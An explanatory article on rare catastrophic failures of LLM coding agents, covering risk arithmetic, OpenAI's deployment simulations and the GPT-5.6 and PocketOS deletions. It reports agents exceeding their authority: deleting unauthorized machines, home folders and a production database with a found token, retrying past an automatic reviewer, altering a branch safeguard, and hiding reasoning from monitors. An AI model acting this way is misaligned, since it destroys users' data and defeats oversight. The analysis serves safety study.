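# Rare catastrophic failures in LLM coding agents: why a model that is reliable most of the time can still introduce architectural damage

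## What a rare catastrophic failure is and how small risks add up

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on text to produce more of it) that edits files, runs commands and calls services in a loop to complete a software task. Earlier programming assistants suggested a line or block of code, and a person decided whether to keep it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) trace the main safety risks of coding agents to the shift from suggesting changes to making them, because a mistake can now alter code, configuration or infrastructure before anyone has looked at it.

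Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, is typical. Asked to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. The model uses each result to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can work on the files in a project folder and run any command that its user could type into the shell, the text window developers use to control a computer. Extensions connect it to outside services. A developer's shell often has working passwords for the company's databases and cloud account, so an agent with access to the shell can often access those too. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but these copies can't reverse its actions on remote databases, services and deployments.

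Many people now use coding agents. OpenAI's Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By August the number of users had passed 20 million, according to the head of Codex, cited in Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

### Frequency, severity and blast radius

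A rare catastrophic failure is an error that occurs in a small fraction of tasks but does far more harm than a typical error. The definition uses two quantities, the failure rate (the share of tasks in which the error occurs) and the severity (how much harm it does). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two to score an agent's safety, a formula taken from classical risk analysis. The paper leaves that score out of its overall reliability average, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

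Severity is harder to quantify. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of recorded sessions in which the company graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live system that customers use) scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Al Hasan and Biswas use a five-point scale. Its top score covers immediate, irreversible harm such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code, while maintainability problems such as needless restructuring score 2, or "low". Both scales suit damage that shows immediately, so a bad design choice would probably score near the bottom of either on the day the agent made it.

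The blast radius of an action is the set of systems, data and users it can harm if it goes wrong, and it depends largely on permissions. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands. The same mistake on one test machine would have taken someone a few minutes to fix.

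### Sudden destruction and architectural damage

People notice some failures within minutes because a table is empty or a website is down. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code server. In another, the agent attempted to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. The cause of such sudden destruction tends to be easy to find because it is one of the last commands in the record. How much the owner can recover depends on the backups.

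Architectural damage is a harmful change to a system's structure that is hard to reverse because later work builds on it. Structure here means the data model, the boundaries between modules, the interfaces, the dependencies or the deployment setup. The change often breaks nothing at first, so people may not find the damage until weeks later, when other code depends on it.

Suppose an online shop's database has a customers table, with one row per person, and an orders table, with one row per purchase. A developer asks an agent to let customers enter a delivery address. The agent adds address columns to the orders table and treats the address on a customer's latest order as that customer's only address. The parcel labels are correct and every test passes. Creating a separate addresses table linked to customers would have taken perhaps an hour longer.

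Three weeks later, the shop wants an account page where customers can correct their address. Customer records do not include an address, so the new code overwrites the address on every order the customer has placed. People who have not bought anything cannot save an address, and the workaround takes a day.

Next, the team adds gift delivery. When a customer sends a present to a friend, the friend's address becomes the default for the customer's next purchase, because the code takes the default from the latest order. The team spends three days adding a "gift" marker, which the checkout, the account page and the label printer must now all check.

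The third feature is a tax report listing where each past order went. The account page has overwritten some of those addresses, so the shop has to piece them together from the courier's invoices. To fix the design, the team must create the addresses table after all, move every customer's data while the shop stays open, and rewrite all the code that reads the old columns. This would have taken an hour at the start but will now take several weeks. The shop may never recover some of the old addresses, even though a log of the agent's work would list all four tasks as successful.

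A real case involved a similar delay, though not the same tangled code. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a large commercial database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the pricing tiers, and it gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for an environment that should have cost about $30. Evidence that agents slow programming is mostly anecdotal so far. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reports that the technology chief of Sentry, a software company, and others see agents produce bloated code that slows development in the long run. The benchmark SlopCodeBench has since measured structural decline directly.

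### Why a high success rate does not bound the loss

An agent with a high success rate can still cause large losses, because the rate doesn't measure how much each failure costs. Suppose that an agent completes 10,000 tasks and fails in 100 of them, a success rate of 99%. Ninety-nine of the failures each take half an hour of a developer's time, which costs $50. The other failure deletes a production database and costs $500,000. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per task over the long run, is then $504,950 divided by 10,000, or about $50.50, and the database deletion accounts for 99% of it.

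The table sets agent A beside two other invented agents with the same prices per failure.

| Agent | Cheap failures | Ruinous failures | Success rate | Loss over 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 99.0% | $504,950 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 99.9% | $500,450 |
| C | 199 | 0 | 98.0% | $9,950 |

Agent B makes a tenth as many errors as A, which would count as a large advance on most benchmarks, but this reduces the loss by less than 1%. Agent C has the lowest success rate, yet its loss is about a fiftieth of A's. Rabanser and colleagues criticize current evaluations because an accuracy score treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same event. The blast radius caps the loss. If agent A had no access to the production database, its worst failure would do much less damage, whatever its success rate.

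### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the chance that a single task ends in a ruinous failure. The task then goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent and p is the same for all of them, n tasks in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Butler and Finelli use this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for programs that control aircraft and reactors, where n is the number of inputs the program receives.

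With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure is about 1% over 100 tasks, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. This rate is illustrative; OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5.6 come later. Fifty developers who each give an agent ten tasks a day reach 10,000 tasks in twenty working days. If 20 million people each gave an agent one task a week at that rate, about 2,000 of them would have a catastrophic failure every week.

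A developer's own good experience with an agent proves little. With the same numbers, agent A would make only cheap errors in nine out of ten trials of 1,000 tasks, and in those trials it would appear to cost about 50 cents a task, a hundredth of its true average.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. The value of p varies a great deal between tasks. Correcting a spelling mistake in a help page carries almost no risk, while changing the structure of a live database is much riskier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each query its own probability and multiply the separate chances of success, so the risk of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a fixed list of tasks with the same average p, unequal probabilities raise this risk. For example, if 9,999 tasks are perfectly safe and one is certain to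 fail, the average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure is 100% instead of 63%. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which is somewhat reassuring if a team knows which tasks those are.

Independence is the more dangerous assumption. Thousands of customers run the same model inside the same software, so a flaw in one release reaches all of them. Suppose 10,000 users each run one task, with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The expected number of failures is one, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. Now suppose that one release in a hundred has a flaw that ruins one task in a hundred. The average failure rate is the same, but all the failures occur in the flawed release, where about a hundred users lose their data at around the same time. The formula's 63% chance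 of at least one failure is far too high in this case, and it doesn't show how many users a bad release would affect at once.

Shared weaknesses also make a second agent less likely to catch the first one's errors. If each agent misses one serious fault in a hundred, both would miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but shared weaknesses make that figure higher. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why independence did not hold for programs that separate teams had written to check one another. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard and that the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments had found that a second version helped, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

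### What a clean record proves

A team might try to estimate how often an agent fails catastrophically by running it many times and counting the failures. If there are none in n runs, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. This bound is the rate p at which n runs without a failure would be only 5% likely, and at any higher rate they would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 2.996/n for large n, which the rule rounds to 3/n.

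*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. No patient in the published series it covered lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Yet the upper bounds on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, because some of the series were so small.

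Showing that a coding agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A hundred clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If it fails once, the team would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

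Prior knowledge can improve on this bound, which is an upper limit rather than a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, which had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But the old product caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and starting from that figure gives a best estimate of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. A developer could likewise start from the record of a coding agent's previous version. This is justified only to the extent that the two versions are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A retrained model may behave like its predecessor on ordinary work but differ in the unusual situations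 that matter here, so the earlier record should count for less. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, without any prior belief, a period of failure-free operation gives only even odds that the next equally long period will be failure-free.

Still, 30,000 runs are possible. At ten minutes each, they take 5,000 hours of agent time, or about half a day on 400 machines. Aviation needs far more testing. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies of a system running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. For coding agents, the harder problem is making the runs realistic and judging their results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts were now about the test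 setup and how each result was judged. A realistic trial of an agent needs working passwords, a database it can destroy, and files as disorganized as a real company's. Architectural damage is even harder to test for, because the result of a run is unknown until somebody has built the next few features on top of it. It is also unclear whether the count must start again with each new model.

Forecasting can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each test query, measure how often a bad one appears, and fit a line through the ten riskiest queries on a suitable scale. They then extend the line to the much larger number of queries expected in use. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method works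 only if the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can otherwise be far too low. They measured risk as the probability that a reply opens with an offensive word. On real prompts labelled "toxic", the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. Neither team tested coding agents on destructive commands. The equivalent gap there would be a test set of ordinary repairs in which no project folder contains a working key to production.

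## The GPT-5.6 file deletions and the simulation that preceded them

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI tested it on cases taken from recorded work to make the tests realistic. The safety report for the release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), states that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond what users had asked for more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Within a week, developers were reporting that Sol had deleted their files, and one had lost a production database.

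### Replaying recorded sessions

Deployment simulation estimates a new model's behaviour before release by having it continue recorded sessions from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI developed the method on ChatGPT conversations. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation only up to and including the chosen message, which they call the prefix. The new model writes the next reply, and a second model grades it. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how common that fault will be after release.

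For coding agents, OpenAI used its own employees' sessions. The prefixes for the GPT-5.6 forecast came from sessions with GPT-5.5 and with an unfinished version of Sol. OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue every prefix, so the two models had the same requests and files. A flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally would distort the comparison between them less than it would distort either model's rate.

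A coding agent's replies usually include commands, and the agent needs their results before it can continue. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI wants to predict, so another language model simulates the tools. This simulator can consult the original session, search a database of past commands and their results, and read from network services without changing anything. It can also run real commands in an isolated container that holds a copy of the project's code as it was at the time, so it can return the true list of files when the agent requests one. If the agent tries to delete a cloud server, the simulator leaves the server alone and writes the reply that the cloud service would probably have sent.

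A monitor, also a language model, then grades the agent's turn. It reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, and assigns a type of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Overstated confidence and false claims of success usually rank lower.

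Level 4 applies only if the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol reach it. An unapproved deletion could therefore score 3 whether it removed one old backup or a company's entire storage, whereas Anthropic's scale of 0 to 10 grades the harm itself.

OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulated sessions were by showing Sol the recorded continuation of a session beside a simulated one and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Williams and colleagues had earlier raised this figure from 11.6% to 49.5%, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, by giving the simulator all the aids described above. These results are good for ordinary sessions but less reassuring about rare disasters, which may depend on a small detail, such as the value of one setting at one moment, that a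 judge comparing two plausible transcripts would have no reason to check.

### What OpenAI found before the release

In the simulation, Sol took severity level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI showed the size of the increase only in a chart and described the absolute rates as low. When employees used Sol for their own work, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. The model tends to treat an action as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its employees use widely. Stressing persistence in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, could make the problem worse.

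One example from OpenAI's internal use shows both causes. A user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a shared server), labeled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol looked for them in one namespace, a subdivision of the system, and did not find them. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running there and force-removed their worktrees, or working copies of a code project. Forced removal discards any changes not yet committed to the project's history. Sol stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

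A rule such as "get permission before deleting" might not have prevented this, because the user had given permission for three specific machines and Sol applied it to three others.

The card also includes a more direct test of destructive behaviour. OpenAI planted a user's changes in a project, gave each model a difficult task there, and checked whether the changes survived. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and Sol scored 0.83. If these scores are shares of runs, the share with damage rose from 12% to 17%. This increase does not show up in a combined measure that also requires a correct solution. Both models scored 0.44 on it because Sol solved a larger share of the tasks in which it did no damage. OpenAI had relied on extra cautionary instructions to prevent overwriting in earlier models. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them, while also trying to make it more autonomous.

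Part of the increase in flags in the simulation could come from better detection. In another set of tests, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more openly in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier for a monitor to catch. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Sol also did slightly worse on the overwriting test, which measures what happened to the files.

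OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. It also warned that the simulation measured risk inside the company and did not directly measure safety for customers, whose requests and computers differ from those of OpenAI's employees.

### The reports of July 2026

Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, posted that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on a Mac. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this happened during a cleanup task. When Shumer asked for an explanation, Sol replied that it had caused a serious loss of local data and had stopped the process, but that many files were already gone. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) quotes this reply and reports that Shumer could not recover the files.

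Three days after Shumer's post, developer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database. According to 鹭羽, Lemos had asked for a small set of basic data to test an application locally. Sol produced the data and ran end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application as a user would. It then began cleanup operations that Lemos had not requested. Vaughan describes these as "destructive integration tests" that Sol ran unprompted. Sol could not restore the database, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier, so at most about an hour of data was at risk.

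A third developer, Joey Kudish, reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. Similar complaints appeared on the forum Reddit.

### How cleanup reached the home folder

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, replied that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly occurred when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. In these cases, the model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory, but made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory instead.

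HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. It holds the location of the user's home folder, which on a Mac or Linux machine contains documents, settings, keys and usually most of a developer's projects. Many programs write settings and caches to that folder. Developers who want a clean test therefore sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder while the test runs, then delete the temporary folder along with any files the programs leave behind in it.

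Sottiaux's statement leaves out the exact commands, but the following pseudocode shows one way the plan can fail. Here the user is called Ana.

```
Step 1, in one shell:
    HOME = a new temporary folder
    run the tests
    close the shell

Step 2, in a new shell:
    (HOME is Ana's real home folder again)
    delete the folder that HOME points to
```

The change to HOME lasts only as long as the shell in which the agent made it. If the agent runs its cleanup in a new shell, HOME has its normal value again, and the command that should have removed a few test files removes all of Ana's files. The cleanup line looks the same in both cases, so neither a person who read only that line nor an agent that assumed its earlier change still applied could tell which folder it would delete.

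A separate variable makes the mistake far less dangerous.

```
SCRATCH = a new temporary folder
run the tests, with HOME set to SCRATCH for the tests only
if SCRATCH is set and lies inside the temporary area:
    delete SCRATCH
```

If the agent loses track of SCRATCH here, the variable is empty, the check fails and nothing is deleted. HOME is an unsafe name to reuse because it normally points to the most valuable folder on the machine.

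Of the two best-known losses, OpenAI's account of an honest mistake fits Shumer's well, as Techzine observes, but it doesn't explain Lemos's, because a production database is not normally a folder inside someone's home directory. The unrequested cleanup after a test in Lemos's case looks more like the case of the three virtual machines, in which Sol applied a limited instruction too broadly. The cleanup also required a working route from a local test to production, and over-broad credentials of that kind are central to the PocketOS case.

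### Full access and the sandbox

Codex can run with different levels of permission. OpenAI documents a read-only mode and a default mode called workspace-write, in which the agent may change files in the current working folder and in temporary folders such as /tmp. The user can have Codex ask for approval for anything beyond that. Some paths inside the working folder stay read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history. Full access removes these limits, so the agent can do anything the user's account can do.

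In workspace-write mode, the sandbox would normally have blocked the faulty cleanup, regardless of the agent's error about HOME, because the home folder lies outside the permitted area. The exception is when a user starts Codex in the home folder itself, which makes that folder the workspace. Protecting Lemos's database would have required a different barrier, such as a block on the network connection to production.

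Vaughan reports that every known GPT-5.6 deletion occurred in full-access mode, with no sandbox or approval prompts. This matches the mechanism, although there were few cases and users seldom publish their setup details. People have reason to choose full access, because an agent that has to ask for approval can't work unattended for hours, and one that can't install software or reach a server can't finish some jobs.

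Automatic review is a compromise in which a second model examines certain commands that the agent wants to run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI later tested how Sol reacted to such refusals and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the decision, almost always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the poorly configured reviewer setup. The reviewer still prevents the harm if it also rejects the second attempt, but the test shows that an agent may treat a refusal as another obstacle to its task. Automatic review therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, while a sandbox depends much less on the agent's cooperation.

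### "Extremely rarely"

Sottiaux said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. This may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it without knowing how many users were affected and how many were at risk. A commentator listed in the AI Incident Database put the views of Shumer's post at 4.5 million, and that much publicity can make a handful of cases look like a widespread problem. But most people who lose files don't post about it, and some may not notice for weeks.

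The failure rate also depends on which users are counted. Suppose five of Codex's roughly 5 million weekly users lost their home folders in one week, a rate of one in a million. If only 1% of users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, and all five were among them, the weekly rate in that group of 50,000 was one in 10,000. A developer deciding whether to turn on full access needs the second rate.

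The simulation predicted the general tendency behind the July deletions, and the card's example of wrongly deleted virtual machines resembles what happened to Lemos. The failure involving HOME would have been harder to predict. If it occurred once in a million tasks, a simulation of 54,000 tasks, the size OpenAI used for its next major model, would have had about a 5% chance of including it. The simulator would also have needed to track what HOME meant in each shell. Even if the failure had appeared, the monitor looks for misaligned behaviour in the model's reasoning, and that reasoning may look proper when the agent mistakenly believes it is deleting a temporary folder. It is unclear whether the monitor would have rated such a case a 3.

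### The repairs

OpenAI initially responded by updating the developer message (standing instructions sent to the model), steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. The change to the developer message partly reversed the approach described in the system card, where OpenAI had dropped extra cautionary instructions in favour of training.

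Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem within days. Two second-hand summaries describe the later repairs. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, improved its automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands and added safety training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays an August report by the news site The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies a deletion's target before carrying it out. OpenAI also removed one way users could turn on full access by accident.

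That last repair raises the possibility that some users did not realize they were in full-access mode, and so had not knowingly accepted the risk. Neither summary gives the number of people affected or the failure rate after the repairs.

Of these measures, verifying the deletion target most directly addresses the cause. An instruction about HOME prevents one known mistake, and training makes many mistakes less likely but rules none of them out. A check at the moment of deletion works even if the agent's plan is wrong, as long as the check correctly determines which files the command will delete.

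### Similar deletions with other models

Determining that can be difficult, as a case from September 2026 shows. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code wiped out a developer's work at that speed. The agent had mishandled Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other folders elsewhere on the disk. A program deleting a project should remove the junction and leave the other folder alone, but if it follows the junction, it deletes that folder's contents too.

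In Shumer's case, HOME pointed to a different place from the one the agent intended, and a junction can cause the same error. A junction is harder to catch because a safeguard that checks only the command's text would find a path inside the project and approve it. To prevent the loss, the safeguard must first follow every link to its real destination, or a sandbox must block changes outside the project. A person watching the screen would probably be too late to stop a deletion running at 470 files a second.

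Claude has also deleted a developer's home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which one name served two purposes. Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed.

Codex had a similar problem before GPT-5.6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but the agent began deleting files across the whole C: drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared for protected files that Windows had blocked from deletion, and reported losing 700 GB. These individual accounts can't show which company's agent is safer, but they make it unlikely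 that the problem was unique to Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra: 34 flags against 73

OpenAI ran a larger simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took 54,218 recorded tasks from employees' use of Codex and had both Sol and Astra continue each one. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's at severity level 3 or above, and none reached level 4.

Counts this small vary by chance. If flags are rare and independent, a count of k has a standard deviation of about √k, so a rough 95% interval is k ± 1.96√k. That is 34 ± 11.4 flags for Astra and 73 ± 16.7 for Sol. Dividing by 54,218 converts the counts to rates.

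| Model | Flags | Rate per task | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135%, or 1 in 743 | 0.104% to 0.166% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063%, or 1 in 1,595 | 0.042% to 0.084% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The measured reduction is 53%, and a similar calculation for the ratio of the two counts gives a range of about 30% to 69% for the true reduction. Less serious flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. In one category, searching for credentials, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol.

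Astra's improvement may be partly due to test awareness, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. The awareness Astra expressed therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, but OpenAI couldn't exclude tasks in which Astra suspected a test without showing it in its reasoning.

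The monitor in the simulation could also have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, because it judges misalignment from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This matters less for destructive actions than for deception, because OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive commands are usually obvious from the actions alone. In a separate test, which used deliberately confusing situations in simulated office software, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for both.

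Flagged actions can also fall far short of catastrophe. OpenAI describes four of Astra's level 3 cases, and none of them destroyed any data, though a user could reasonably object to all of them. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages while looking for the cause of duplicate notifications. In another, a user had asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only the main branch into production. In the other two, it bypassed an application's access controls to add test users to a staging database, and gave a scheduled helper broader permissions than its job required. Some of these actions raise the chance of a later disaster by increasing the damage a future mistake could do.

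At Sol's rate, the fifty developers from the earlier example would see about 13 flagged actions over their 10,000 tasks. At Astra's rate, they would see about 6. The number of serious losses depends on what share of flagged actions cause one, which OpenAI has not published. If the share were one in a hundred, Sol would cause a serious loss about once in 74,000 tasks, or around 270 times a week if 20 million people each gave it one task a week. If the share were one in 10,000, there would be about three such losses a week. The flag rate may also leave out accidental errors like the one with HOME.

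Users of the GPT-6 family have continued to report destructive actions. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, for more than $10,000 in losses. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. One complaint isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but the reported incident is another example of a narrow request that led to much broader changes.

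### How accurate the forecasts are

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts, also covered 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

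The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that rates would stay the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better estimate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed between models, so the old rate was already a good estimate. Developers most need a warning when a new model behaves differently from the last one, and simulation is most useful in those cases.

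In its worst error, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A coding agent's environment is much harder to imitate, since one session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on earlier ones. In a check on Codex sessions, however, Williams and colleagues found similar simulated and real rates when the same model produced both.

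A fivefold error in either direction would put Astra's true rate of level 3 flags between 0.013% and 0.31%, a far wider range than the statistical interval in the table. The comparison with Sol is more reliable than either rate alone, because both models went through the same simulator.

### Failures too rare to simulate

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. If the sample contains no cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show what the failure would look like. They suggest sampling risky sessions more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. For instance, a team could include sessions that involve deletions or production systems at ten times their share of real traffic,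 then give each one a tenth of the weight when calculating the overall rate.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach, extrapolating from the riskiest test queries. They converted p, a query's probability of a bad result, to the scale −log(−log p). On this scale, the value exceeded by one query in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on tends to rise in roughly equal steps, so they could extend a straight line through the highest values to rarer queries.

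Suppose a team reruns each recorded coding session many times. It finds that one session in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of ending in a destructive command, and that one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. On the converted scale these are −1.93 and −1.53, a difference of about 0.41. If the value rises by the same amount with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest session in 10,000 has about a 4.6% chance of ending in a destructive command, and the riskiest in a million has about a 26% chance. The team would expect a large deployment to include a few sessions in which destruction was quite likely, even though it had never tested one that dangerous.

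Rerunning 1,000 sessions 1,000 times each, at ten minutes a run, takes about 167,000 hours of agent time, or about 17 days on 400 machines. That is a lot, but feasible. Choosing the sessions is again harder, because employees who work behind a sandbox don't produce sessions in which an agent could delete a home folder.

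## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

GPT-5.6 Sol could delete Bruno Lemos's production database only because a local test could reach the live system. The loss at PocketOS shows in more detail how such access can arise. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later published its own.

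### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it is authorized. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web addresses for PocketOS's services.

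The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's system carried it out immediately, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept its backups in the same place. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Clients who had joined in the previous three months no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

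Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup. News of the recovery, which was apparently complete, came on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

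### Where the chain could have broken

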